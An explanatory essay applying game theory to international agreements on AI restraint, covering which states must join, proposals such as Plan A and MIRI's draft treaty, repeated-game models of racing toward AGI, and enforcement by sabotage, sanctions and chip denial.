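Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. Under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides, and under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, the sea comes in over the lowest wall, however high the others are. Eradicating polio is also a weakest-link problem, because one country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the rest. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, do add up, and Monaco emits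 so little that its refusal to make them would hardly matter.

Those who claim that an agreement needs every state treat AI restraint as a weakest-link problem. If the most advanced project anywhere determines the danger for everyone, the world is only as restrained as its least restrained state. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) discusses weakest-link problems in a separate chapter from mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do. On this view, AI is both kinds of problem.

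But free riding is a smaller problem under a weakest-link rule than under the others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that people would free ride least under a weakest-link rule and most under a best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. The landowners are in a stag hunt with many players, because a landowner whose neighbours have all built their walls has every reason to build his own to keep his fields from flooding.

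AI restraint resembles the sea wall if a country that races ahead alone would lose control of its system and suffer with everyone else. The comparison fails if that country would come to dominate, because no landowner profits from a flood. So anyone who argues that one defector would both ruin an agreement and gain by doing so is describing a harder problem than a weakest link.

### Fragility in large groups

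Suppose that any defection ruins an agreement, and that each state independently has a 98% chance of complying. The chance that every state complies is 96% with two states, 82% with ten, 67% with twenty and only 2% with the 193 members of the United Nations. Each state would need a 99.8% chance of complying to make an agreement among twenty as reliable as the one between two.

A stag hunt also requires more trust when more states are involved. In the first stag hunt table, a state should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its one rival will too. If it has nineteen rivals and any one of them can spoil the hunt, it needs to be more than 96% confident that each will hold back.

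States don't decide independently, though. They see the same accidents and read the same research, so whatever convinces one government that AI is dangerous, or that a treaty is a sham, will probably convince others. Suppose half of each state's 2% risk of defecting comes from a shared cause that would make them all defect. An agreement among twenty states would then hold 81% of the time, compared with 67% if they decided independently.

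States also react to one another. One defection may lead to several more, so an agreement that fails is likely to fail completely. These reactions can also help an agreement form, since each state that visibly holds back makes it safer for the next to do so.

The calculation also treats a defection by Luxembourg as being as damaging to the agreement as one by China. And it keeps the 98% fixed, although a state's willingness to comply depends on what it would gain by leaving.

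### Treaties that enforce themselves

Barrett built a theory of treaties on that last point and set it out most fully in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. Since nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the earlier example of ten states, each state gains 2 by racing and lowers every other state's payoff by 1, so if all ten race, each gets −7. Suppose a coalition holds back only if its members gain by doing so together. Three members would gain nothing, because each would give up 2 and escape a harm of 1 from each of the other two. Four members would each gain 1, raising their payoffs to −6.

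The coalition of four is self-enforcing. If one member left, the other three would start racing again, and the deserter's payoff would fall from −6 to −7. An outsider has no reason to join, because it gets −3 by racing while the four members hold back and would get −5 as a fifth member. Outsiders benefit from the members' restraint and end up better off than the members, who get −6.

The table repeats the calculation for different amounts of harm.

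| Harm each racer does to each other state | Gain per state if all ten hold back | Size of self-enforcing coalition | Gain per member of that coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 2 |

The coalition shrinks as the gains from cooperation grow. When racing does little harm, restraint is worthwhile only if all ten states take part, so each one knows that its departure would end the treaty. When racing does great harm, restraint is worthwhile for three states on their own, and the other seven can keep racing. Each of the three then gains only 2, compared with the 16 each state could have gained if all ten had held back. This is discouraging for AI, where supporters of an agreement think the gains would be enormous.

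The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided this trap by changing the payoffs. Its members agreed not to trade the chemicals with outsiders or import products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from them. The treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that nearly every country eventually took part.

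Suppose that each of the ten states gets 0.5 from trading with each of the others, and that members stop trading with outsiders. A state that joins early loses most of its trade, and so does a state that stays out after most others have joined. With a harm of 1, a state gains by joining once seven others have joined. If all ten are in, a state that leaves gains 2 by racing and loses 4.5 in trade.

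The remaining problem is that no state wants to sign first. A participation threshold of eight solves it, because no signatory gives up anything until eight states have signed. After that, the last two states are better off joining.

### Free riders and defectors

A country that refuses to cut its emissions benefits from other countries' cuts but gains little power over them, whereas an AI defector may overtake the states that held back. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) also compares AI with fishing. Overfishing becomes less attractive as fish run out, because there is less to catch. AI capability doesn't run out with use, and a first mover may compound its lead. Everyone can also see a fishery collapse, while a rival's AI progress is largely hidden.

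We can add this to the example by supposing that a defector also takes 1 from every state that holds back. A state that deserts the other nine then gains 11 instead of 2, far more than the 4.5 it loses in trade. Trade with each partner would have to be worth more than 1.2 to keep that state in the agreement. The gain from defecting is also greatest when everyone else has joined, whereas an ordinary free rider gains 2 however many others cooperate.

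An AI agreement may therefore need stronger penalties than the Montreal Protocol did. But all ten states in the example can pull ahead, an ability most real states lack.

### Which states have to be inside

A more useful rule than "every country" is that an agreement needs only the states that could reach a dangerous capability before the members could notice and respond. Suppose the members would need six months to discover an outsider's project and another six to stop it or catch up with it. They could safely leave out a state that would need three years to build a dangerous system, but not one that would need nine months.

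Which countries an agreement needs depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A system that could defeat every other military probably takes far more compute than one that could help terrorists design a pathogen, so an agreement against superintelligence could need far fewer countries than an agreement against misuse.

Few states could build superintelligence, judging by compute. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-funded states with their own laboratories, data centres and chip factories would have the resources to attempt the first project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that the largest American technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's GDP.

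Even China is far behind in AI compute. In October 2025 it had about 15% of the world's total, while American firms controlled nearly three quarters. At that ratio, a training run that took three months on all the American firms' chips would take about 15 months on all of China's.

China's models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its compute, only two or three months behind according to Asia Society. A follower can stay close with fewer chips by copying the leaders' methods, but if the leaders stop, it has to develop its own, and chips matter more. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's methods. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

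Both figures are assumptions about a scenario, but they make it hard to leave China out. A coalition without China would have to detect a Chinese project and respond to it within a year at most, and neither sanctions nor new data centres work that quickly. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the United States.

The next state after the United States and China is much further back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, they expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years. They add that it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. Two years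 is a fairly long time to notice a giant data centre and put pressure on its owner. So the agreement could begin without the third-placed developer's government, as long as its members watched that developer from the start.

Some states matter because their companies make AI hardware, even though they probably couldn't build superintelligence themselves. In a separate essay, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, describes how few companies make this hardware. (MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence.) American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron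 dominate the market for the memory these chips use.

If the United States, China and their close allies acted together, an outsider could hardly make state-of-the-art AI hardware. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea stayed out and sold to anyone, many more states could become dangerous. The test of which countries an agreement needs therefore has to cover suppliers as well as developers.

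Governments already cooperate over this supply chain. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that 24 countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led consortium. An American official at its June event called innovation and investment the surest path to prosperity, so its members have not agreed to restraint. But Washington could use the consortium to propose common rules on chips.

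### Why more states may come to matter

Data centres can move to new countries. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build them, largely because big projects progress fastest there. If projects in the United States were delayed by a year, it would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A country that hosts a data centre is not a serious developer if a foreign company owns the chips and supplies the models, but its government could seize the chips. An agreement would therefore have to cover the countries where the chips are as well as the companies that own them.

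Better training methods could greatly increase the number of states an agreement needs. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. Their draft agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 such chips today. If the trend continued, about 11,000 would be enough after two years and about 400 after five. After eight years, an unmonitored cluster of 16 could train the system.

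Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research towards superintelligence as well as large training runs. They say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the number of possible defectors small.

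Open weights give an outsider a better starting point. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model with them. A state that downloads published weights doesn't have to repeat the work that went into them, and nobody can recall the copies. The state still needs compute to improve the model, but the model may help with the research. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes a group of forecasters who advise against publishing the weights of frontier models for this reason. In their scenario, getting from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence could take only two months at full speed, so a secret project that obtained such a model would already be most of the way there.

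Smuggling weakens the controls that keep chips away from outsiders. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), smugglers are probably bringing large volumes of AI chips into China despite American export restrictions. A country with a smaller programme could presumably use similar middlemen.

The importance of a few hidden chips is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, in less than four years that 1.5% could do as much as all the country's chips can do today. Both figures can be right only if the agreement slows the discovery of better methods, or if a decisive system takes much more compute than the country has today. Astral Codex Ten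 also concedes that an agreement becomes impossible without trust once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous system.

### Whom the proposals would bring in

The estimate about hidden chips comes from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A would slow AI through an agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's draft also starts with those two countries, but would halt progress towards superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that could start without either of them.

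| Proposal | First members | Treatment of outsiders | Offer to those who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | United States and China | Joint control of new chips, which go only to licensed customers | Data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates |
| MIRI's draft | United States and China, then as many others as possible | No chips, bans on their AI services, sanctions, disruption of dangerous projects | Supervised compute, technical help and shared monitoring costs |
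| Middle-power agreement | Any states with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Trade restrictions, rising to complete economic isolation | Trade with members and joint protection against retaliation |

Plan A comes closest to saying that only two countries matter. The United States and China would jointly control new chips, find nearly all existing ones and put them in data centres that both could audit. Other countries would later become observers with little say. Astral Codex Ten says their membership "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes a broader agreement in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His version eventually includes every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, which is close to the test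 above.

A few other countries would have a larger role as hosts. In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, the data centres could be destroyed without an attack on either country's homeland. The hosts would get money, jobs and a share of the new economy. They would also agree to house another power's most valuable machines, knowing that someone might destroy them.

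The plan's weak point is its dependence on the suppliers' cooperation. Astral Codex Ten describes chip-making countries other than the United States and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands might ask for more than observer status in return for giving two larger powers control of their most important exports. If a supplier refused, the United States and China could no longer be sure where new chips were going.

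Scher and colleagues write that the halt MIRI proposes "must extend to all countries", while the MIRI Technical Governance Team says that an agreement can work without worldwide adoption. Both can be true if the halt has to reach every country but not every country has to sign. Members would deny non-members the chips needed to train frontier models. They would also watch for secret projects and, as a last resort, disrupt them. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a non-member's existing chips would become less useful unless better methods made up for it.

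Countries outside the agreement would still cause problems for members, who would have to pay to monitor them and might suspect one another of moving secret research there. AI companies in those countries could undercut firms that had to follow the rules, and the regulated firms would then lobby their own governments against joining. A few researchers who emigrated could greatly help a small programme. The draft agreement would therefore forbid members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere in the world and fund safer work for former AI developers.

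A few states would hold most of the power even as more countries joined the agreement. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China, and could later admit other states with significant power over AI. A state that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own chip clusters, and the others could still act against it if it then raced. In Barrett's terms, the draft reduces what a state gains by leaving and increases what it loses by staying out. The founders would also pay much of the early cost of monitoring, since smaller countries might otherwise find membership too expensive.

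The middle-power agreement would start without the superpowers, the states it most needs to include. Its premise is that countries such as Germany or Brazil can't compete in a race to superintelligence, and that their best alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and proposes that these countries instead join together to put pressure on the superpowers.

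As in the Montreal Protocol, a threshold would keep early signatories from bearing the full burden before the group had any influence. The European Union, Japan, Britain and other rich democracies could meet the GDP requirement, but they would need India or several other populous countries to reach 20% of the world's population, or about 1.6 billion people. Once the agreement took effect, each new member would make trade with the group more valuable. If one superpower joined, the other would face isolation from most of the world.

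The group's influence would depend on its members as well as its size. If it included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, it could cut off new hardware that even the United States needs. Without them, its main threat would be to restrict general trade, and a superpower could threaten the same in return or offer individual members a better deal to leave.

Timing is also a difficulty because, according to the paper, diplomatic and economic pressure should work best early, before AI research is largely automated. A superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept years of isolation for a chance at total victory. It would be in a similar position to the defector in the ten-state example, which stands to gain 11 and lose only 4.5 in trade.

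Middle powers could also try to compete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that they could pool enough compute to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…* advises against trying because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It recommends that they build factories, robots and chips instead, which would give them something to bargain with.

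A successful joint project would give its members a say over how AI developed. But more competitors usually meant more risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A third group at the frontier would also make an agreement harder to reach. The United States and China could no longer make an agreement first and bring in the group's members later, because the group could continue the race if the other two stopped.

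## Can the threat of retaliation keep states in an agreement?

In a prisoner's dilemma, every member of an agreement has a reason to leave it. No court can punish a state that defects, but the other members can. They can start racing too, sabotage the defector's project, stop trading with it or cut off its supply of chips. Such a threat deters a state only if the punishment would harm it more than defecting would benefit it, the others would carry it out, and it would take effect before the defector had won.

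### Why repetition helps

In a single round, no one can punish a defector because the game ends before anyone can respond, but states that choose again every year can retaliate. In the first table, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 1 for holding back alone. If both states follow a strategy called grim trigger, each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A defector gains 1 in the first year, when it gets 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, when it gets 2 instead of 3. A state therefore does better by holding back if the game has a better than even chance of continuing after each year.

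Tit for tat is more forgiving than grim trigger. A state that uses it holds back in the first year and then copies whatever its rival did the year before. If the rival races for one year and then holds back, it gets 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, and both states hold back from then on. With these payoffs, tit for tat deters defection under the same condition as grim trigger.

The two strategies differ more when a state wrongly concludes that its rival has raced. Under grim trigger, both states then race forever and get 2 a year. Under tit for tat, they take turns racing, each getting 4 one year and 1 the next, until one of them chooses not to retaliate. Grim trigger's threat is also hard to believe, because racing forever hurts the punisher too. Both states would do better to make a new agreement after a defection, and a state that expects a new agreement has less reason to keep the first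 one.

A general result called the folk theorem covers many such strategies. According to RAND, which cites a 1986 proof by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, players can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end and they care enough about the future. But the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium. A state that expects its rival to race forever does best to race as well.

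In theory, the threat of retaliation fails if both states know which round is the last. If two states know that they will play for exactly ten years, neither can punish anything that happens in the tenth, so both race then. Since they will race in the tenth year whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. People don't always reason this way. The two players in the 1950 experiment did not settle into mutual defection over their hundred rounds.

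### When AGI ends the game

AGI could be a last round of this kind. If the first state to build it wins a lasting advantage, the others have no later round in which to punish that state. RAND therefore extended its one-round model to a game that continues only until AGI arrives.

In each round, both states choose whether to race or hold back. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, and the states collect an interim payoff from the AI they already have and play again. With probability 1 − *p*, AGI arrives, the states get the payoffs from the one-round model, and the game ends. RAND doesn't assign numbers to the interim payoffs, so the table uses illustrative ones. The other values come from the earlier example (A = 10, B = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1).

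| What happens in the round | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| AGI does not arrive | 1.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both rows are prisoner's dilemmas, so only the fear of what happens later can keep a state from racing.

On average, *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives. If both states always hold back, each expects 6 + *p*/(1 − *p*). If both always race, each expects 5 + 0.8*p*/(1 − *p*). Under grim trigger, a state that defects races alone for one round, and then both race until the end. Its expected payoff is:

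(1 − *p*) × 6.6 + *p* × (1.3 + 5 + 0.8*p*/(1 − *p*))

| Chance that AGI does not arrive (*p*) | Value of restraint | Value of defecting | Immediate gain from defecting | Later loss from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 12.81 | 0.33 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.85 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 6.43 | 6.61 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The threat of permanent retaliation (grim trigger) sustains restraint when the chance of AGI in each round is 10% and, narrowly, when it is 50%, but not when it is 70%. As AGI becomes more likely, the immediate gain from defecting grows, because racing alone matters most in the round when AGI arrives, and the expected punishment shrinks, because it happens only if AGI has not arrived yet. With these numbers, the threat fails once the chance of AGI in a round passes about 58%.

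At *p* = 0.5, five sixths of the punishment is the expected cost of the catastrophe that a permanent race might bring, and the rest is lower interim payoffs. A greater shared danger therefore supports restraint in two ways, by making defection less attractive and by making a permanent race worse. If *c* rises from 1 to 1.2, grim trigger works even at *p* = 0.3, although a single round would still be a prisoner's dilemma. A bigger prize has the opposite effect, and restraint fails at *p* = 0.5 if A rises from 10 to 12.

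In another version of the model, each state chooses once and keeps to its choice until AGI arrives, so neither can punish the other. Mutual restraint can still be an equilibrium if careful development brings a higher payoff than racing before then, perhaps because customers prefer reliable systems. If racing alone brought only 0.9 a round instead of 1.3, restraint would hold without the threat of retaliation when *p* was above about 86%.

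RAND keeps *p* constant and lists this as a limitation. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.9 now, but both states know that it will fall to 0.3 in the fifth year and stay there. Both will race from then on, whatever has happened before, so neither can deter the other from racing in the fourth year by threatening to race later. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails from the first year, just as it does with a known last round.

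Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive can keep states in the agreement. If *p* is 0.9 and might fall to 0.3 after any round, grim trigger still works as long as the chance of the fall is below about 40% each time. A shared, confident forecast of AGI's arrival date could therefore make restraint harder to enforce.

Whether the threat works also depends heavily on the length of a round, which is how long a state takes to notice a defection and respond. Suppose AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within a year. If states take a year to respond, *p* is 0.3 and the threat fails. If they take three months, *p* is about 0.74 per round, and the threat works comfortably even with the interim payoffs cut to a quarter.

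In July 2026, RAND argued that states or firms that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead in the longer competition that follows if they were even modestly better at managing risks and recovering from accidents. If so, retaliation after AGI would still hurt the winner. But states that expect the winner to dominate will discount later punishments, even if that expectation is wrong.

### When the shared danger enforces restraint

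In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line, and only the shared disaster described earlier can end it. Each developer's speed lies between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk until a developer passes it. Developers are "pacing" when they advance exactly as fast as the threshold.

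A developer's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. If both slow down from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's continued progress still reduces its profit growth. Fudenberg and Koh compare both amounts with the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that represents the danger of racing.

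In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The table shows what each developer earns per unit of its initial profits if both start level at the threshold and the discount rate is 3.

| Effective hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
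| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, both developers prefer racing, so they have nothing to agree on. At 0.9, both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race forever. At 1.2, a developer at the threshold would gain by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slowed down, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The risk of disaster sustains pacing in this model, whereas other models rely on retaliation. In the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, each developer's choice depends only on the current positions of the two developers and the threshold, so neither punishes past behaviour. A developer that is behind races until it catches up. The leader waits for it, because going further past the threshold would expose the leader itself to disaster.

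Fudenberg and Koh show that grim trigger, the threat of permanent racing, can also sustain pacing in their model. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat can work whenever both developers prefer pacing forever to racing forever. That preference is not enough in RAND's model. At *p* = 0.3, mutual restraint was worth 6.43 and mutual racing 5.34, yet the threat failed because a defector races alone for a whole round before its rival responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival responds at once.

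That problem returns when a developer can't immediately see what its rival is doing. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case in which each developer sees its rival's capability only after a fixed lag. A defector can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

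An agreement can survive a longer lag when racing is more dangerous. If we apply Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.61 time units when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing survives any lag, because racing isn't worth the risk even if the rival never finds out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow it.

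Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because developers give up less by waiting for it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45, previously too low to sustain pacing at all, would then rule out permanent racing. An agreement may also be easier to sustain if it starts early. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, a pause means a long wait during which the danger persists and growth is lost, so the leader may prefer to keep racing.

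Fudenberg and Koh apply their results to states only tentatively. A government should be readier than a company to slow down, because it would bear more of the harm from a disaster, while a company counts only its own lost profits. But no developer in the model can use its lead to disable the other. If a hidden lead could let a state dominate its rival, the state would have more to gain from secret racing than these formulas imply, and the rival might have no chance to race in response.

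### Sabotage

Sabotage could stop a defector before AGI arrives, even when it is too late for rivals to respond by racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that the great powers deter one another this way, and call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds.

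*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes retaliation that would start with cyberattacks and the poisoning of models, and could escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might be enough to make states avoid provocative projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that something like this will happen whether or not anyone plans it, because no great power would stand by while a rival gained the means to dominate it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a 2025 reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, adds that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. The largest AI projects are also vulnerable because they need billions of dollars of hardware in data centres that are too big and hot to hide underground easily, and because most laboratories have weak security.

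Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so the saboteur doesn't have to survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who was responsible. In the payoff table, sabotage lowers T by making a state that races alone less likely to win.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. In RAND's one-round numbers, restraint is worth 6 and racing is worth 6.6 if sabotage fails. If sabotage works 90% of the time and leaves the racing state no worse off than if it had held back, racing is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 6.6 = 6.06, still slightly more than restraint.

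But the gain is so small that any loss above 0.06 would outweigh it, and a doomed project wastes a great deal of money. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. The objection is stronger if winning brings domination. If successful racing were worth 15 more than restraint, a 10% chance of escaping sabotage would be worth 1.5.

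It is doubtful that sabotage would work 90% of the time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that it would usually delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on at a slower pace.

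If sabotage alone can't guarantee failure, a state may have to threaten wider harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the action succeeds. Threats of punishment are harder to believe and more likely to lead to war. A state that gains 0.6 by racing, and sees a 20% chance that its rival will carry out the threat, will hold back only if the harm from punishment would exceed 3. If it gains 15, the harm would have to exceed 75.

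A state also has to know what will provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors with little human involvement. Progress towards this point is gradual, so a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. The AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the plan assumes.

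Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Small attacks could also show a rival which actions would bring retaliation. On speed, they say most projections put months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

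MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. That would delay some of AI's benefits but leave more time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines once states have ways to inspect each other's projects. The two sides disagree more about how to get those inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage, but MIRI objects that a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see.

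The greatest danger is escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security, helped by AI itself, could block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the only option. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. The threat also works only on leaders who already believe that others fear superintelligence enough to attack. But an open race carries a risk of nuclear war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to know which risk is greater. They think deterrence can work only temporarily, because better training methods will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

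Given these dangers, Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and less than the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security lets rivals watch a project and disrupt it without missiles, though it presumably also makes the project easier to steal.

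Delaney also estimates how likely the threat is to work if the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The figures are his own judgements, but the calculation shows why sabotage is an unreliable basis for an agreement, since all three steps together can be improbable even when each is more likely than not.

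His estimate concerns sabotage without an agreement. If both states had agreed to hold back, a saboteur would be enforcing rules that its victim had accepted, and it would not be racing ahead itself. Delaney expects the United States to be more willing to accept a slowdown if China also limits its AI. So an agreement could make the threat of sabotage more credible, and that threat could give states a reason to make the agreement.

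### Sanctions

Sanctions are less dangerous than sabotage, but slower. They take away some of a defector's income in every round after it defects, but barely change its chance of winning. Like grim trigger, they never take effect if AGI arrives first.

In RAND's repeated model, a sanction that starts one round after a defection lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds on average, which is nine rounds at *p* = 0.9 but only 0.43 of a round at *p* = 0.3. The threat of racing is not enough by itself to prevent defection at *p* = 0.3, so sanctions would have to lower the defector's payoff by another 0.43 a round to keep it in the agreement. That is more than half of the 0.8 that a state gets in each round of mutual racing. Sanctions of this size on a major economy would be extraordinary, and a government that expected to dominate the world within a year or two might still accept them.

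Whether other states would impose sanctions depends on how many share the loss of trade. In the earlier example of ten states, the defector loses 4.5 in trade when the other nine cut it off, while each of the nine loses only 0.5. In an agreement between two states, both lose the same amount. But even in the larger group, each member could save its 0.5 by continuing to trade and leaving the punishment to the rest, so the members would also need a way to punish those who broke the sanctions.

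Sanctions are less likely than sabotage to start a war, and governments can lift them if they find they made a mistake. But the target can respond with its own restrictions, and a state that expects sanctions can stockpile what it needs before it defects.

### Denial of chips

Cutting off a defector's chips reduces its income and, by limiting its compute, makes it less likely to win, so T falls. AGI may also take longer to arrive, which gives every other threat more time to work. In the repeated model, if a chip shortage raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.5, grim trigger would again deter defection.

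The threat to cut off a defector's chip supply is fairly credible because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply for months or years. But a defector keeps the chips it already has. If it needed only another six months to build a decisive system, a ban on new chips would come too late. Denial was also far less effective in Sytsma's simulations when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development.

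The threat of cutting off chips can't hold every member to an agreement equally. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so the United States could use this threat against China far more easily than the reverse. China would need another way to punish an American defection, and might turn to sabotage for lack of a milder option.

The United States also already restricts chip exports to China, without any agreement on restraint. A punishment that a state suffers whatever it does gives it no reason to behave differently. To use chips as an incentive, Washington would have to offer to relax its controls if China held back, and restore them if China defected. China could break its promise and keep the chips it had already received, but putting them in data centres that both sides could inspect or shut down would reduce that risk.

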